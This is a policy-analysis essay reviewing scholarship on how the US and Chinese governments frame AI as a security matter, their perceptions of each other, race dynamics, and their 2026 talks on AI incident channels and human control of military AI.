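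In Zeng's account, the state talks about security because it needs the cooperation of people it does not fully command. The leaders of the bomb programme could requisition a factory with a decision from the Central Special Commission, but leaders who want a thousand companies and city governments to invest in AI have to persuade many of them. Although Zeng's study is about the language of national security, the AI effort it describes is therefore more like a guided private industry than a weapons programme.

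Zeng also warned that this language could turn China inward and harm its AI industry. The continued release of open models does not support this warning, but the travel approvals and the Manus decision partly do, because both make China less attractive to researchers and investors with interests abroad.

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes a security dilemma, in which each side's effort to make itself safer alarms the other. ChatGPT made Chinese officials fear both falling behind and losing control of political speech, so they regulated chatbots and promoted Chinese ones. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States. The sequence is convincing, but DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's private venture, so its success was only partly a result of Chinese policy.

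*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) studied the United States through 25 texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news media. It found two kinds of official language. Threat-based language names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, while risk-based language describes possible harms and supports precautions through ordinary regulation. Biden's 2023 executive order mostly used risk-based language. Technical organisations more often described AI as a danger to all humanity, a framing scholars call "macrosecuritization". China's Qiushi essay of November 2026 also used this framing.

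Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells submitted their study before DeepSeek released R1, and official American language has since moved towards the language of threat. The House chairmen name China as the adversary throughout, and the administration justified sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models by citing the danger from foreign intelligence services. The study recommends the language of risk because it leaves more room for long-term cooperation.

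The two governments may mean different things by the same words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared policy texts from 2023 to 2025 by mapping which terms appear within about 15 words of each other. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with robustness and reliability. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with stability, and the most influential terms concerned generated content and its labelling.

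This finding matches the political emphasis of the Chinese chatbot tests. But the study measures vocabulary, and its American texts include the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. It also describes the United States as managing AI mainly through markets, which does not fit the chip controls or the June 2026 order.

### Each side's picture of the other

Several writers argue that the Chinese and American governments are reacting to exaggerated views of each other. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China wrote that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", and that Beijing wanted to keep the underlying technologies under "Party-state control". Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University replied in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

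*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the view that the race between China and the United States is largely a fiction promoted in the West, and that the real race to AGI is among American companies. It also quotes journalists who spoke privately with Biden's senior staff and came away convinced that the staff cared more about beating China than about any other AI concern.

Fear of an AI race can help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, but warns that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-style program" for AGI. A Chinese planner who read this could reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing a state project to build it.

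The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng describes Americans as pursuing AI like divine enlightenment while fearing that China will get there first (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*). Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a state-linked think tank in Beijing, was more sceptical of comparing AI with the atomic bomb. In a December 2025 article for China-US Focus, Li attributed the Manhattan Project's success to specific historical conditions.

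Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that politicians and companies in both countries use fear of the other to resist safety rules. Abiri thinks weaker rules bring little benefit because leads do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models, for example, shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. China softened its chatbot rules in 2023, when it believed it was behind. But in 2026 both governments added restrictions while the rivalry was intensifying, so fear of a rival can lead governments to add controls as well as remove them.

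Misperception explains only part of American policy. An official who knew that DeepSeek was a private company under Liang Wenfeng's control could still support the chip ban, because the PLA can download whatever DeepSeek publishes. Rivals feel less safe when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, a problem central to *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025). The chip controls also gave China a real threat to respond to.

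How far each side goes depends more on whether it believes the other's AI developers are part of a state project. If Chinese developers carry out Beijing's orders, an American company has good reason to avoid even a downloaded copy of Qwen. If they are mostly private firms competing for customers, testing each model and restricting dangerous uses makes more sense.

### Talks and restraint in 2026

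The two governments have also begun to talk about the dangers of AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in China-US Focus that Biden and Xi made their first substantive joint statement on AI's national security risks in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

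Xi then visited Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after three days of meetings the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. An incident channel is useful even between rivals. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, American officials would want a quick way to say it was not an attack.

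The leaders still disagreed about rules, with Xi calling for AI to be kept under human control and Trump resisting curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Each took a similar position in Shenzhen on 19 November, at their third meeting of the year, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) covered. The meeting went ahead even though Washington had issued its rule on rented chips only days before.

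The two sides described the Shenzhen talks differently. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the Chinese account quoted by Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a principle Xi had already stated in September.

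Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But he first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered "major" military operations. The first wording would require a person to approve each shot by an automated air defence system, while the second might only require a person to order the operation.

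Voice of America found no agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI in the written statements released after Trump and Xi's talks. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
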